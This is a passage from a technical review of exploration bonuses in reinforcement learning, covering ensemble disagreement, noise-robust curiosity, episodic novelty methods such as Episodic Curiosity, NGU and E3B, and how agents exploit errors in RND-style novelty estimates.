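The agent overvalues some plans because it ignores what it will learn while carrying them out. If two neighbouring states each offer a bonus of 0.5, a plan to make ten moves between them seems to earn a total bonus of 5, although the first visit to each might settle most of the uncertainty. Shyam and colleagues saw this in the chain, where the agent planned to loop between pairs of uncertain states instead of visiting many different ones.

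Sekar and colleagues extended planning to images with Plan2Explore. The agent learns a world model that compresses each image into a short description and predicts how the description will change. Five small networks then predict the features of the next image, and the bonus is the variance of their predictions. The formula divides by k − 1 instead of k, which makes the two bonuses in the earlier example 0.13 and 0.0004. The agent trains its exploration policy only on sequences predicted by the world model.

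After Plan2Explore had explored without task reward, the researchers gave it the reward function for a task such as walking or flipping. The agent practised the task inside its world model, without further experience of the environment. It outperformed earlier methods of exploring without task reward and nearly matched an agent that had received the task reward throughout. Robotics researchers still use world models to guide exploration. *Learning to See through Action*, a paper from 2026, adds a curiosity signal from a world model to guide a robot towards experiences that improve its vision.

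Ensembles of full-sized models need a lot of memory and compute. In *Variational Dynamic for Self-Supervised Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), which compared several bonuses, an ensemble had 26.47 million parameters and a single forward model had 2.65 million. Using fewer models can reduce performance. In *An Adversarial Objective for Scalable Exploration* (2020), MAX outperformed a rival method when it had 16 or more models but did worse with small ensembles. Plan2Explore needs less memory and compute because its five networks share one world model.

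### When models agree or disagree for the wrong reasons

Disagreement measures epistemic uncertainty only if the models differ where data is missing and agree where it is plentiful. Networks with the same design, trained on mostly the same data, often make the same mistakes. If every room has had white walls, all five models may predict white walls behind an unopened door. The variance is then zero, so the agent gets no disagreement bonus for opening the door. Jarrett, Tallec and colleagues (2023) note in *Curiosity in Hindsight* that ensemble members often settle on the same outputs too early.

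Models can also make the same prediction about something they have failed to learn. If a pixel lights up exactly when two others differ, models too simple to represent that rule will all predict 0.5, so the bonus vanishes even though none of them has learned the rule. Pathak and colleagues want the agent to move on from things that are too hard to predict, just as it should from noise. Their example is a robot arm playing with a bunch of keys, where the position of each key is extremely hard to predict.

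The opposite failure occurs when models disagree about things that do not matter. The calculation for the coin-flip pixel assumed that the models always receive the same input. On a television that never repeats a picture, the input includes the current picture, so it is new every time. Until the models learn that the next picture is unrelated to the current one, their different starting weights will give different predictions.

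Experiments support this, at least for large and varied sources of noise. In *How to Stay Curious while avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation*, Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2022) gave agents an action that set off noise. In MiniGrid, where the noise filled about half of a small observation, the ensemble agents explored as well as before. In the Super Mario Bros. and Space Invaders tests with photographs, the noise trapped the ensemble agents. Random pixels, which are even less predictable than photographs, harmed them considerably more in Super Mario Bros. The ensemble's loss of coverage in the MountainCar test by Hou and colleagues fits this pattern.

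### Predicting the noise and subtracting it

Mavor-Parker and colleagues avoid ensembles by training one network with two outputs. For each pixel, the network predicts both the next value, p, and the variance around it, v. Their aleatoric mapping agents (AMAs) receive

bonus = (y − p)² − ηv

summed over all pixels, where y is the value that follows and η is the weight on the predicted noise. At the coin-flip pixel, a trained network predicts p = 0.5 and v = 0.25, so with η = 1 the bonus is 0.25 − 0.25 = 0.

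The environment never shows the agent the variance, so the network has to learn it from its own errors. Training minimises

(y − p)²/v + λ log v

The first term makes it costly to predict a small variance where errors are large, and the second prevents the network from predicting a huge variance everywhere. If the average squared error has settled at e, the best choice is v = e/λ. The average bonus from noise is then

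e(1 − η/λ)

So noise remains attractive if η is smaller than λ, and the agent loses bonus by watching it if η is larger.

Results from Super Mario Bros. fit this formula. Mavor-Parker and colleagues tried five settings, each with and without an action that brings up photographs, and recorded the furthest distance the agents reached:

| η | λ | Average bonus from noise, by the formula | Distance without noise | Distance with noise |
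|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 0.8e | 1,092 | 451 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5e | 568 | 516 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 725 | 814 |
| 2 | 1 | −e | 616 | 715 |
| 2 | 0.1 | −19e | 598 | 641 |

The noise reduced the distance only in the two settings where the formula gives a positive bonus. The setting that did best without noise was also the most vulnerable to it, so a designer who tunes the method in a noise-free environment could easily choose that setting.

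In MiniGrid, the results are harder to explain. With η = 1 and λ = 0.1, agents found 100 new states without noise and 92 with it. With λ = 1, they found 85 without noise and only 5 with it, although the formula then gives noise an average bonus of zero. Mavor-Parker and colleagues attribute the need for a small λ to MiniGrid's sparse observations. They also raised all negative bonuses to zero here, which may have contributed because a bonus that fluctuates around zero would become positive on average. A λ of 0.1 makes the network overestimate the noise tenfold, which keeps nearly all the fluctuations below zero.

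But the overestimate applies to every kind of error. Once the variance output matches the errors in some place, the bonus there disappears, even if the agent could still learn to reduce those errors. At this setting, the method works more like a novelty bonus that fades than a way to separate the two kinds of uncertainty.

Even with η and λ both at 1, the method depends on how quickly each of the two outputs learns. In the corridor that the model learns steadily, the squared error is still 0.81 after two visits. If the variance output has also reached 0.81 by then, the agent gets no bonus there, even though the model still has most of the corridor left to learn. If the variance output learns slowly, noise keeps earning a bonus until that output catches up. Mavor-Parker and colleagues acknowledge that variance estimates may be unreliable in unfamiliar territory. An overestimate there would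 give the agent a negative bonus for arriving somewhere new.

A high η keeps an agent away from noise, but it also discourages the agent from crossing a noisy room to reach unexplored ones. In the two games, the researchers set η to 2 and λ to 1, so watching the coin-flip pixel would reduce an agent's reward by 0.25 per step.

Adding noise hardly affected AMAs in MiniGrid at the chosen settings. In both games, AMAs performed significantly better than prediction error, RND and the ensemble when noise was available. Without noise, RND and prediction error on inverse-dynamics features did better than AMAs, which predicted raw pixels.

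In Bank Heist, a version of AMA that used inverse-dynamics features did not get stuck endlessly entering and leaving mazes, and it covered more of the maze. The pixel version learned that the police do not chase a driver who robs no banks, and so explored in very long episodes. Of its five runs, two covered the maze extremely well, two covered it well, and in the fifth the agent stopped exploring.

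### Explaining the noise in hindsight

Someone who bets on a hidden die and loses could not have predicted the result, but can work out afterwards that the die must have shown another number. Jarrett and colleagues use this example to argue that an agent understands a situation if the outcome makes sense in hindsight. In their method, one network looks at the state s, the action a and the next state s′, and produces a code z for whatever the agent could not have foreseen. Another network, f, then reconstructs the next state from s, a and z. The agent receives

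bonus = (1/c)‖s′ − f(s, a, z)‖² + log[p(z | s, a)/p(z)]

where c is a positive constant. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second measures how much the code reveals about the state and action, and it averages zero if the code is independent of them.

For the coin-flip pixel, the code can record whether the pixel lit up, which makes the reconstruction perfect. The flip doesn't depend on the state or action, so the second term is log 1 = 0, and the agent gets no bonus.

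The second term is meant to keep the code from including information that the agent could have learned to predict. Without it, the code could copy the whole next state, and the reconstruction error would be zero everywhere, even in places the agent knows nothing about. Suppose a building has ten rooms, each with walls of a different colour, and the agent visits them equally often. If the code contains the colour, f never has to learn which room has which colour. But the code then depends on the room. The chance of "red" is 1 in the red room and 0.1 overall, so the second term is log 10, or about 2.3. Training pushes the code to drop the colour, and the agent keeps receiving a bonus for the room until it does.

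This works only if the method detects the leak. Jarrett and colleagues estimate the second term with another network, the critic, which learns to match codes to the states and actions that produced them. For each transition, the critic compares K codes: the true one and K − 1 from other transitions. The estimate cannot exceed log K. With K = 8 the limit is about 2.1, so the critic would miss part of the leak in the ten rooms. An undertrained critic will miss more. On the first visit to a room, the critic cannot distinguish permanent red walls from random ones, and a leaking code could make the room look familiar just when the agent should explore it.

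Jarrett and colleagues prove that if c is small enough, the bonus is at least as large as the KL divergence between the true transition probabilities and those of the agent's model. The bonus also falls to zero once training reaches the best possible settings, provided the networks can represent the environment exactly. As with the inequality for Learning Progress Monitoring, a small bonus guarantees that little remains to be learned, but the result doesn't rule out a large bonus in the same situation. The theorem assumes the exact value of the second term, whereas the critic's estimate of it tends to be too low.

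The researchers added the method to BYOL-Explore, a prediction-error method that learns its own features, and called the result BYOL-Hindsight. They tested it in a maze where the agent had to get past four barriers, with three runs per setting. Without noise, agents using either method passed all four. When the barriers moved at random, BYOL-Explore agents rarely got beyond the first two. When doing nothing made a layer of random pixels appear, BYOL-Explore agents did nothing endlessly, and RND agents also did much worse. BYOL-Hindsight agents passed all four barriers in every setting.

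In Montezuma's Revenge with sticky actions and no task reward, BYOL-Explore made no progress, while BYOL-Hindsight discovered most of the rooms. Without sticky actions, the two did equally well, so the extra networks did not noticeably hurt performance. BYOL-Hindsight also scored higher in most of ten hard Atari games with sticky actions, though with only one run per game.

The results from Bank Heist are less informative because the trap in this game raises the score, and Mavor-Parker and colleagues had found that agents that avoided it scored poorly. BYOL-Hindsight scored far higher than BYOL-Explore, which Jarrett and colleagues take as a sign of exploration, but a high score alone is weak evidence about whether an agent has escaped the trap.

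### Remembering past surprises

In *Beyond Surprise*, Le and colleagues propose a surprise memory that rewards the agent for unfamiliar prediction errors instead of large ones. A memory network stores past prediction errors and reconstructs the latest one, and the bonus is the size of the reconstruction error.

Once a model predicts 0.5 for the coin-flip pixel, its error is always +0.5 or −0.5. The memory network soon learns to reconstruct both, so the bonus fades even though the errors stay large. On a big screen of static, every frame produces a new pattern of errors, so the memory network has much the same problem as RND has with static that never repeats.

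## Memory of the current episode and distance in steps as measures of novelty

The surprise memory of Le and colleagues stores prediction errors. Other methods store the observations themselves, in a memory that starts empty in every episode, and give the agent an episodic bonus when it meets an observation unlike any in that memory. A lifetime bonus, such as RND or an ordinary visit count, compares each observation with everything the agent has seen in training.

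### Why shuttling stops paying

In the earlier example, an agent rewarded for changing its observations could earn 5 each time it opened or closed a door. With an episodic bonus, the open door and the closed door each count as new only once per episode, so the agent then has to go somewhere else to earn more. The bonus can fall at the next step, without waiting for a network to train.

In *Exploration via Elliptical Episodic Bonuses*, Henaff, Jiang and colleagues (2022) tested how much three existing methods depend on a visit count for the current episode. The methods were RIDE; NovelD, which rewards a rise in RND's error from one observation to the next; and AGAC, which rewards a policy for differing from a second policy that learns to imitate it. All three include the count in their bonuses, though their inventors had presented it as only a heuristic. Without it, all three failed to learn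 in MiniGrid.

But a count is useful only if observations repeat. In MiniHack, a set of dungeon tasks, each observation includes a clock, so every count stayed at 1 and NovelD failed. When Henaff and colleagues counted only the agent's position, NovelD did very well on navigation tasks and failed on tasks that required other skills. Counting the game's text messages had roughly the opposite effect. A designer who doesn't know in advance which features matter needs another way to compare observations that never repeat exactly.

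### Episodic Curiosity

Savinov and colleagues compare observations by the number of steps between them. In their method, Episodic Curiosity, an observation is novel if the agent would need more than a few steps to reach it from any observation in memory.

A comparison network takes two observations and estimates the probability that they are at most five steps apart. It learns from pairs of observations in sequences the agent has recorded. Pairs up to five steps apart are labelled "near", pairs much further apart are labelled "far", and pairs in between are left out. In one version, the network trains beforehand on random behaviour and then stays fixed. In another, it retrains on the agent's own behaviour as the agent learns.

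At each step of an episode, the algorithm works as follows:

1. The network compares the new observation with each of up to 200 in memory.
2. The 90th percentile of the resulting probabilities becomes the similarity score, C. Savinov and colleagues found the maximum too sensitive to single errors.
3. The agent receives the bonus α(β − C), where α sets the scale and β is 0.5 in the mazes. The bonus is negative if C is above 0.5.
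4. If the bonus is positive, the observation goes into memory. When the memory is full, it replaces a random entry.

The fourth step is necessary because the agent moves one step at a time. If the memory kept every observation, each new one would be near the one before it, and the agent would never earn a bonus.

The percentile weakens the protection against shuttling. In a full memory, about 20 of the 200 entries must count as near before C rises above 0.5. An agent that goes back and forth in a new place can therefore keep collecting the bonus until that place fills about a tenth of the memory. This also means that only about ten separate places can be familiar at once. After that, new entries push out old ones, and an explored place can become novel again within the same episode.

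Savinov and colleagues compared the method with ICM in the ever-changing DMLab mazes where ICM agents had spent their time tagging walls. They also trained an "oracle" agent that was given its true position and earned a bonus for covering the map.

| Test | No bonus | ICM | Episodic Curiosity, fixed network | Episodic Curiosity, retrained network | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward, goal never in the starting room | 8.6 | 11.2 | 24.7 | 40.5 | 54.3 |
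| Task reward, maze with doors | 1.5 | 2.7 | 8.5 | 19.8 | 29.4 |
| Coverage, no task reward | 191 | 72 | 475 | 472 | 796 |

The agents with Episodic Curiosity did not keep firing, because the view after a shot is only one step from the view before it. When the goal could be in the starting room, the version of Episodic Curiosity with the fixed network scored no better than an agent without a bonus (26.2 against 27.0). In a Doom maze that never changed, both ICM and Episodic Curiosity reached the goal every time, but ICM took at least twice as long to learn.

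### When a television counts as near

The argument about firing also applies to a television, because the agent was only one press away from whatever picture comes up. Savinov and Lillicrap give a different reason for the television losing its appeal: all the shows end up in memory. That works only if there are few shows, and they are all new again in the next episode. The argument from distance should work for any number of pictures, provided the comparison network has learned to ignore them.

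The network can learn from its training data to treat a new picture on the television as novel. Suppose an agent chooses at random among ten actions, one of which switches the television to a picture the agent has never seen. The probability that the picture is still the same is 0.9⁵, or 59%, after five steps and 7% after 25 steps. A changed picture is therefore evidence that two observations are many steps apart. If the television has only three pictures, the old one often returns by chance, so the probabilities are 73% and 38%, and a changed picture is weaker evidence.

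Savinov and colleagues tested this by covering a quarter of the agent's view with a television that showed either white noise or pictures of animals. The table shows the share of its original score that each agent kept in the maze where the goal was never in the starting room.

| What the television showed | Oracle | Fixed network | Retrained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| New noise at every step | 65% | 54% | 64% |
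| One of 3 pictures, changed by an action | 65% | 56% | 51% |
| One of 10 pictures, changed by an action | 66% | 41% | 44% |
| One of 30 pictures, changed by an action | 67% | 30% | 41% |
| New noise, changed by an action | 65% | 46% | 31% |

The oracle's bonus depends only on position, so its losses must have another cause, such as the covered view. With noise at every step, the agents with the retrained network lost almost nothing more than the oracle did. Scores fell further when the agent could change the pictures, and the loss grew with the number of pictures, as expected from the argument about clues. Retraining should weaken the clue, because an agent that presses constantly sees a different picture at every step, but the agents with the retrained network still lost the larger share of their score to noise they could trigger.

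In every version, agents with Episodic Curiosity still scored higher than agents with ICM or no bonus, although the lead was small for the fixed network with 30 pictures (7.4 against 6.3 with no bonus). Savinov and colleagues did not test a supply of thousands of varied photographs, which would be harder because most of them would be new to the comparison network. They did show that the bonus can hurt exploration when the network is used in surroundings unlike those it was trained in. With a network trained in a single room with unchanging textures, agents in the mazes scored 43 for coverage, compared with 191 for agents with no bonus.

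### Never Give Up

Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues (2020), in *Never Give Up*, combined an episodic bonus with a lifetime one. The episodic part is an approximate count. The agent stores the inverse-dynamics features of each observation and compares the latest with its nearest neighbours in memory:

episodic bonus = 1/(√ΣK + 0.001)

K measures how similar a neighbour is. It is 1 for an exact match and about 0.001 for a neighbour at the typical distance. With ten neighbours at the typical distance, the bonus is 9.9. With ten exact matches it is 0.32, and it can't fall further because only ten neighbours enter the sum. An agent that shuttles therefore always receives some bonus, but only about a thirtieth of what it would receive for visiting new places. The typical distance is a running average, so if an agent stays among similar observations, the average shrinks and small differences gradually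 have a larger effect on the bonus.

RND supplies the lifetime part, which multiplies the episodic bonus by a factor between 1 and 5. A place the agent has never seen in training can earn up to five times as much as one that is new only in this episode. As RND's prediction error shrinks, the factor falls to 1, leaving only the episodic bonus.

The features used to compare states matter as much as the memory. Badia and colleagues built a maze whose layout changed every episode and whose walls took on random colours at every step. With inverse-dynamics features, the agent followed each branch to its end before turning back. With features from an untrained network, it learned to avoid touching the walls, which ended the episode, and then went back and forth between two positions. The new colours made each return look like a new state, so the agent could keep earning a bonus within a single episode,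 without the memory being cleared.

### E3B

Henaff and colleagues' own method, E3B, extends counting to observations that never repeat. Its bonus is

bonus = φᵀC⁻¹φ, where C = λI + the sum of φᵢφᵢᵀ over earlier steps in the episode

Here φ is the list of inverse-dynamics features of the current observation, I is the identity matrix and λ is a small constant that keeps C invertible. The bonus is high when φ points in a direction that was rare in earlier observations. Suppose there are two features, λ is 1 and the agent has seen (1, 0) nine times. C then has 10 and 1 on its diagonal, so another (1, 0) gets a bonus of 0.1 and a first (0, 1) gets 1. An observation in between, such as (0.6, 0.8), gets 0.36/10 + 0.64, or about 0.68. If each state has its own separate feature, the bonus is close to one over the visit count.

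Unlike a plain count, this bonus gives some protection against static that never repeats, because random features gradually fill every direction in feature space. With 256 features of roughly equal size, the bonus after t steps of static is about 256/t, compared with 1/t for an unchanging view such as a blank wall. The bonus for static therefore fades within the episode but remains far larger than the bonus for the wall. Inverse-dynamics features should remove much of this difference, unless the agent's actions can change the picture.

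E3B outperformed the other methods across 16 MiniHack tasks, though no one had specified which part of the observation it should use. When Henaff and colleagues stopped clearing the memory between episodes, E3B did significantly worse. They also trained agents without task reward in Habitat, a simulator with scans of 1,000 real interiors. In buildings they had never seen, E3B agents revealed significantly more of the map than agents with ICM, RND or NovelD.

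### Novelty as distance in time

The comparison network in Episodic Curiosity recognises what is near but barely distinguishes between 20 steps and 200. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Episodic Novelty Through Temporal Distance*, showed this in a spiral maze and replaced the yes-or-no question with a distance:

d(x, y) = log[p(y | y)/p(y | x)]

where p(y | x) is the discounted probability of being in state y at a later time after starting in x. If the agent always gets from x to y in n steps, p(y | x) equals γⁿ × p(y | y), and the distance is n × log(1/γ). With γ at 0.99, each step adds about 0.01. The bonus is the smallest distance from any state in memory to the current one, so a single exact match reduces it to zero. In the hardest of their MiniGrid mazes, agents with this bonus needed half as much experience as agents with NovelD, the best of the older methods.

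Jiang and colleagues expect distance in time to ease the noisy-TV problem because it doesn't depend on what states look like. The definition supports this only for a television with few pictures. Any picture can appear after one button press, but the agent can't choose which. If it keeps pressing, the distance to a given picture is −log of the average of γᵀ, where T is the number of presses until that picture appears. With ten equally likely pictures, each is as far away as a place about ten steps down a corridor. With 1,000, the equivalent is 240 steps, so an exact measure of this distance would make new pictures very rewarding.

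Noise may affect the learned distance less, because a network tends to treat similar observations alike. When Jiang and colleagues added random noise to every MiniGrid observation, NovelD failed, E3B still did reasonably well and their own method did best. But that noise was the same everywhere. When Hou and colleagues put a local or controllable source of noise in their 3D maze, agents with this bonus explored less of the maze than they did without noise.

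### Episodic or lifetime?

In *A Study of Global and Episodic Bonuses for Exploration in Contextual MDPs*, Henaff, Jiang and Raileanu (2023) compared the two kinds of bonus directly. Their main test used MiniHack rooms with lava walls that ended the episode on contact. They varied the number of maps and based the bonuses on simple counts of either the agent's position or the game's messages. They also tried multiplying the two bonuses. The table shows the average task reward over five runs, out of a maximum of about 1.

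| Task | What the bonus counts | Maps | Lifetime | Episodic | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lava rooms | Position | 1 | 0.99 | 0.83 | – |
| Lava rooms | Position | 3 | 0.59 | 0.92 | – |
| Lava rooms | Position | 10 | 0.02 | 0.78 | – |
| Lava rooms | Position | New each episode | 0.00 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| Corridors | Position | 1 | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.91 |
| Lava rooms | Messages | New each episode | 0.99 | 0.59 | 0.97 |
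| Key and locked door | Messages | New each episode | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.99 |

With a lifetime count of positions, repeated visits to the top left corner in one map use up the bonus for that corner in other maps, where it may contain the goal. The episodic bonus avoids this because its counts restart each episode. But when the bonuses counted messages, the lifetime bonus worked better even in changing maps, because a message about an opening door is a sign of progress in any map. The choice between the two bonuses therefore depends on whether what they count keeps its value from one episode to the next, and it can lose that value for reasons other than a change of map.

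Tests with images gave the same pattern. E3B did well and RND did poorly in Habitat, where each episode took place in a different building. The reverse was true in Montezuma's Revenge, which is the same in every episode. Multiplying the two bonuses gave results close to RND's in Montezuma's Revenge and between RND's and E3B's in Habitat. Adding them did not meaningfully improve on E3B in MiniHack, probably because the lifetime bonus shrinks during training until the episodic bonus dominates the sum.

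### What clearing the memory costs

When an agent's memory is cleared at the start of each episode, it can earn a bonus again for rooms it has already visited a thousand times. In an example from the 2023 comparison, several corridors lead away from the start, only one has task reward at its end, and an episode is just long enough to walk down one. Suppose there are ten corridors of 50 steps each. With an episodic bonus of 1 per new position, every walk earns 50, so an agent that has learned to walk down one corridor has no reason to try another, and the chance that it picked the right one is 1 in 10. With a lifetime bonus of 1/√N, where N is the number of visits to a position, a second walk down the same corridor earns about 35, while a walk down a new one earns 50.

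Rewarding an agent for revisiting familiar places can be useful, because unexplored rooms often lie beyond them. Badia and colleagues want the agent to keep returning to familiar places that it may not have fully explored. Their results show that the lifetime part of the bonus still matters, since an agent with a single policy scored 8,700 points in Montezuma's Revenge with it and 3,000 without it. In Pitfall!, where many rooms look alike, the agent scored higher without it, though the results varied widely between runs.

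An episodic bonus also never runs out, so it can keep competing with the task reward after exploration is no longer useful. In Pong, the single-policy agent averaged −9.4, while the same learning algorithm without a bonus averaged 20.9. Badia and colleagues therefore trained 32 policies in one network, with weights on the bonus from 0 to 0.3, and used the policy with weight 0 to play. This raised the Pong score to 19.6, but in Breakout the agent still scored 533, compared with 838 without a bonus. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) notes that E3B and NovelD lack the mathematical form that would guarantee that the bonus doesn't change which policies are best.

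The agent also needs a memory of its own to use an episodic bonus well. The bonus for a room depends on whether the agent has already visited it in this episode, which the current view may not show. Badia and colleagues gave their agent a network that carries information from step to step, and fed it the previous bonus. Without a memory like this, an agent facing two identical doors can't tell which one it has already been through.

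## Errors in the learned estimate of novelty

An agent that sees its environment as images can't look up how often it has been somewhere, so a network has to estimate how new each observation is. The estimate can be too high, so that a familiar state keeps earning a large bonus (false novelty), or too low, so that a new state earns almost nothing because what the network learned from other states carries over to it (false familiarity).

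An agent can exploit the bonus only when the learned estimate of a state's novelty is too high. It can then keep returning to that state for the excess bonus for as long as the error lasts. An estimate that is too low instead leads the agent to leave places unexplored.

### How training selects the errors

Even small errors matter, because training moves the policy towards whichever states give the largest bonus. Suppose an agent knows 100 states equally well and the correct bonus is 0.1 in each. The network's estimates are right on average but have a standard deviation of 0.05. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the highest of the 100 estimates will be about 0.225, so an agent that goes to that state receives more than twice the correct bonus. With 10,000 states, the highest estimate would be about 0.29.

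In random network distillation (RND), the bonus is a trained network's error in imitating a fixed random one. If the bonus is too high in some place, it usually corrects itself, because each visit gives the trained network, called the predictor, another example to learn from. The error there falls, and the agent moves on. An agent that plans inside a learned world model gets this correction only once it acts in the real environment.

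RND does not correct false familiarity, where the bonus for a novel state is too low. The agent has no reason to visit that state, and training on it would lower the bonus further. To exploit RND for long, an agent therefore needs an error that persists as the predictor trains on the states the agent visits.

### What a fixed target removes

Of the four causes of prediction error that Burda and colleagues list, RND's fixed target is meant to remove randomness and lack of capacity.

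To test the part about randomness, the researchers changed only the predictor's task, so that it predicted random features of the next observation from the current observation and the action. Agents with this bonus did significantly worse than RND agents in Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye and Solaris, and about as well in three other hard games. In Montezuma's Revenge, they ended up moving back and forth between two rooms. Because of sticky actions, which sometimes repeat the previous move, an agent near the boundary could not know whether its next step would take it across. The researchers saw similar behaviour in Private Eye and Pitfall!. These agents were exploiting their bonus, and RND removes the incentive because images of both rooms soon become familiar.

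The claim about capacity is weaker. If the two networks have the same design, the predictor can in principle become an exact copy of the target, but training may never find that copy. RND depends on this failure. An exact copy would match the target on every possible input, so the bonus would vanish even in rooms the agent has never entered. Burda and colleagues raise this objection themselves and answer it with their test on handwritten digits, where the error stayed higher for digits the predictor had rarely seen. However, a designer has little control over how large the remaining error is in any particular room.

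### Scaling and training speed

The fixed network can't adapt to the scale of its inputs. Burda and colleagues warn that without rescaling, its output may hardly vary from one observation to another, so the bonus would carry little information about what is new. They subtract a running average from each input, divide by a running standard deviation and clip the result to between −5 and 5. The clipping can hide novelty, since values six and 60 standard deviations above the average both become 5.

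A count-based bonus fades on a fixed schedule, but how fast RND's bonus fades also depends on how its predictor trains. When Burda and colleagues ran more copies of a game in parallel, they had to train the predictor on a smaller share of the observations to keep the bonus fading at the same rate. With 1,024 copies instead of 32, that share would be about one in 32.

*Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) criticises RND because its bonus is a distance between network outputs, not a statistic about visits. According to *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (2026), seemingly small choices in the fixed network and the training can substantially affect how well RND works. Its proposed method uses many random networks instead of one and adds constraints that keep the trained networks able to learn. Both changes proved important for reliable exploration.

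Le and colleagues measured some of the error that remains. In their 3D maze, RND gave a relatively large bonus for plain walls, which the agent sees all the time, because the predictor never imitated the target perfectly. In a grid world with a key and a locked door, they recorded the bonus along a hand-designed route through every cell of a room. RND often gave high bonuses not only to the important cells but also to the cells around them. Since no policy chose this route, the measurement shows false novelty but not exploitation.

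Pseudo-counts, which derive a visit count from a density model, are also sensitive to small errors. In the earlier example, one more viewing raised an image's probability from 0.02 to 0.0201, which gave a pseudo-count of about 196. If the model had raised it to 0.0202 instead, the pseudo-count would have been about 98 and the bonus about 41% larger. If training had lowered the probability, the pseudo-count would have been negative. Yang, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Exploration and Anti-Exploration with Distributional Random Network Distillation*, note that accurate density estimates need many samples, so they are least reliable where visits are few. They describe no agent that exploited such an error.

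### RND in front of a television

RND's main weakness under noise is images that never repeat, and two experiments recorded what the agents did when they met such images.

Bhaskara and Wang also ran a second version of RND in their half-noisy grid world. This version received the 200-pixel pattern on display instead of the agent's position. Its agents tended to move to the noisy half, much like agents with a prediction-error bonus. Their world models ended with an average error of 6.84 in the learnable half, about three times that of agents whose RND received positions.

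The policy was clearly exploiting the estimator, and only the input to RND differed between the two versions. The novelty estimate was accurate for the random patterns, which were each new, but not for the place, which the agent had visited many times. Supplying the position solves the problem in a grid, but a robot with a camera would first have to work out its position from the images.

The other record comes from the maze in which the agent carries a television, where Le and colleagues counted how often agents chose to watch. RND agents consistently did so more often than agents that combined RND with the surprise memory. The counts leave out agents with no bonus, so they don't show how much of the watching was due to RND. But RND also gave the white noise a high bonus, and its agents earned little task reward, so exploitation is very likely. Le and colleagues suggest that learning to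 imitate a random network on noise takes too many samples.

Other evidence is indirect. Hou and colleagues found that RND's coverage fell in MountainCar. In a grid world where lava kills the agent, agents without a bonus earned an average task reward of 0.78, while RND agents earned 0.25. Le and colleagues attribute this to hard-to-predict views near the lava. However, the five RND runs had a standard deviation of 0.35, and a bonus with too much weight could also have lowered the scores. In the task with the key and the door, RND raised the average from 0 to 0.48.

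Burda and colleagues describe a behaviour they call "dancing with skulls". Once RND agents had collected as much task reward as they reliably could in Montezuma's Revenge, they often kept jumping back and forth over a moving skull, slipping between laser gates and stepping on and off disappearing bridges. Burda and colleagues suggest that such dangerous moments are hard to reach and therefore rare in the agent's experience. If so, the bonus was correct at first. But the behaviour makes these moments more common, so a bonus that stayed high would have become too high for their actual novelty. Without a record of the bonus over time, it is unclear whether this happened.

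### Distributional RND

Yang and colleagues compared RND's bonuses with bonuses based on visit counts and found mismatches both before and after training. Before training, every state is equally new and should earn the same bonus, but RND's two random networks differ more on some states than on others. After long training, the bonus should depend on how often the agent has visited each state, but the prediction errors are by then so small that RND hardly distinguishes common states from rarer ones.

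Their correction, Distributional RND (DRND), uses N fixed random networks. Each time a state comes up, the algorithm picks one of them at random and trains the predictor towards its output. The predictor can't match them all, so its best output after n visits, f, is the average of the n outputs drawn so far. Let μ be the average of the N fixed outputs for this state and B the average of their squares. A single draw has variance B − μ², and an average of n draws has variance (B − μ²)/n. On average, therefore,

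f² = μ² + (B − μ²)/n

and rearranging this gives an estimate of 1/n:

1/n ≈ (f² − μ²)/(B − μ²)

Suppose two fixed networks give 1 and −1 for some state. Then μ is 0, B is 1 and the estimate is f². After 100 visits, f is the average of 100 values, each 1 or −1 with equal probability, and f² averages 0.01. Its square root is typically around 0.1, like the count-based bonus.

A single estimate can be far off, though. If the two outputs are 0 and 1, the estimate after 100 visits still averages 0.01 but has a standard deviation of about 0.2. It is negative nearly half the time, and then it has no real square root. Averaging over a network's many outputs should reduce this scatter. DRND also adds a second term, the squared distance between f and μ, which is more reliable when there have been few visits.

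Yang and colleagues tested both methods on 100 randomly chosen datasets. They measured the mismatch between the actual and the ideal bonuses as a KL divergence, which is zero for a perfect match.

| Ideal bonus | RND | DRND |
|---|---|---|
| Before training: the same for every state | 0.0377 | 0.0070 |
| After training: proportional to 1/√n | 0.0946 | 0.0476 |

DRND did better both before and after training, although the results after training varied widely between datasets. The theory behind the method does not explain the improvement before training. For simple linear networks, Yang and colleagues prove that the expected difference between two states' bonuses is proportional to 1 + 1/N, where N is the number of networks. Increasing N from one to infinity would only halve the difference, and every bonus would shrink by the same factor, so the relative differences would not change.

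DRND agents learned faster than RND agents and reached higher final scores in Montezuma's Revenge, Gravitar and Venture. With a simulated robot hand, they did better at tasks such as hammering, but not significantly better at turning a pen. Each comparison used five runs. The results suggest that a more accurate estimate of novelty helps exploration, but scores cannot show whether the RND agents had been returning to states whose novelty bonuses were too high.

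Nor would a perfect count solve the problem of the television, since static that never repeats always counts as new.

### When the network generalises too far

Suppose a state is a position x along a corridor, the target's output is 2x, and the predictor can learn any straight line. After training on positions 0 and 1, the predictor matches the target everywhere, so its error at position 100 is zero and the agent gets no bonus for going there. A target that rises and falls like a wave would be harder to extrapolate, so distant positions would stay novel. But if the wave changed too quickly, the predictor would again produce false novelty, because it would keep making errors at positions it had trained on many times.

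*Mitigating Overgeneralization in RND via Spectral Target Design* (Jeong, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analyses this problem with a simplified mathematical model of both networks and shows that the bonus depends jointly on the target and on which patterns the predictor learns easily. The paper replaces the random target network with random waves whose range of frequencies the designer can set. This improved novelty detection and the agents' performance in tests that included Atari games and robot-arm tasks.

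*Seeing Before Colliding* (2026) used RND as a safety cost, so that an agent would lose reward in unfamiliar situations. The input was 44 numbers describing the agent's own body and movement. The predictor matched the target almost immediately, and the cost became nearly constant. This may not have been false familiarity, because the range of possible observations was small and the agent may really have seen most of it.

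If a designer subtracts the novelty estimate from the reward, a policy can exploit underestimates of novelty. Such penalties are common in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns only from a fixed set of recorded data. The penalty is meant to keep the policy close to the recorded actions. A policy can avoid it by choosing unfamiliar actions whose novelty the network underestimates, and the agent collects no new experience that would reveal the mistake.

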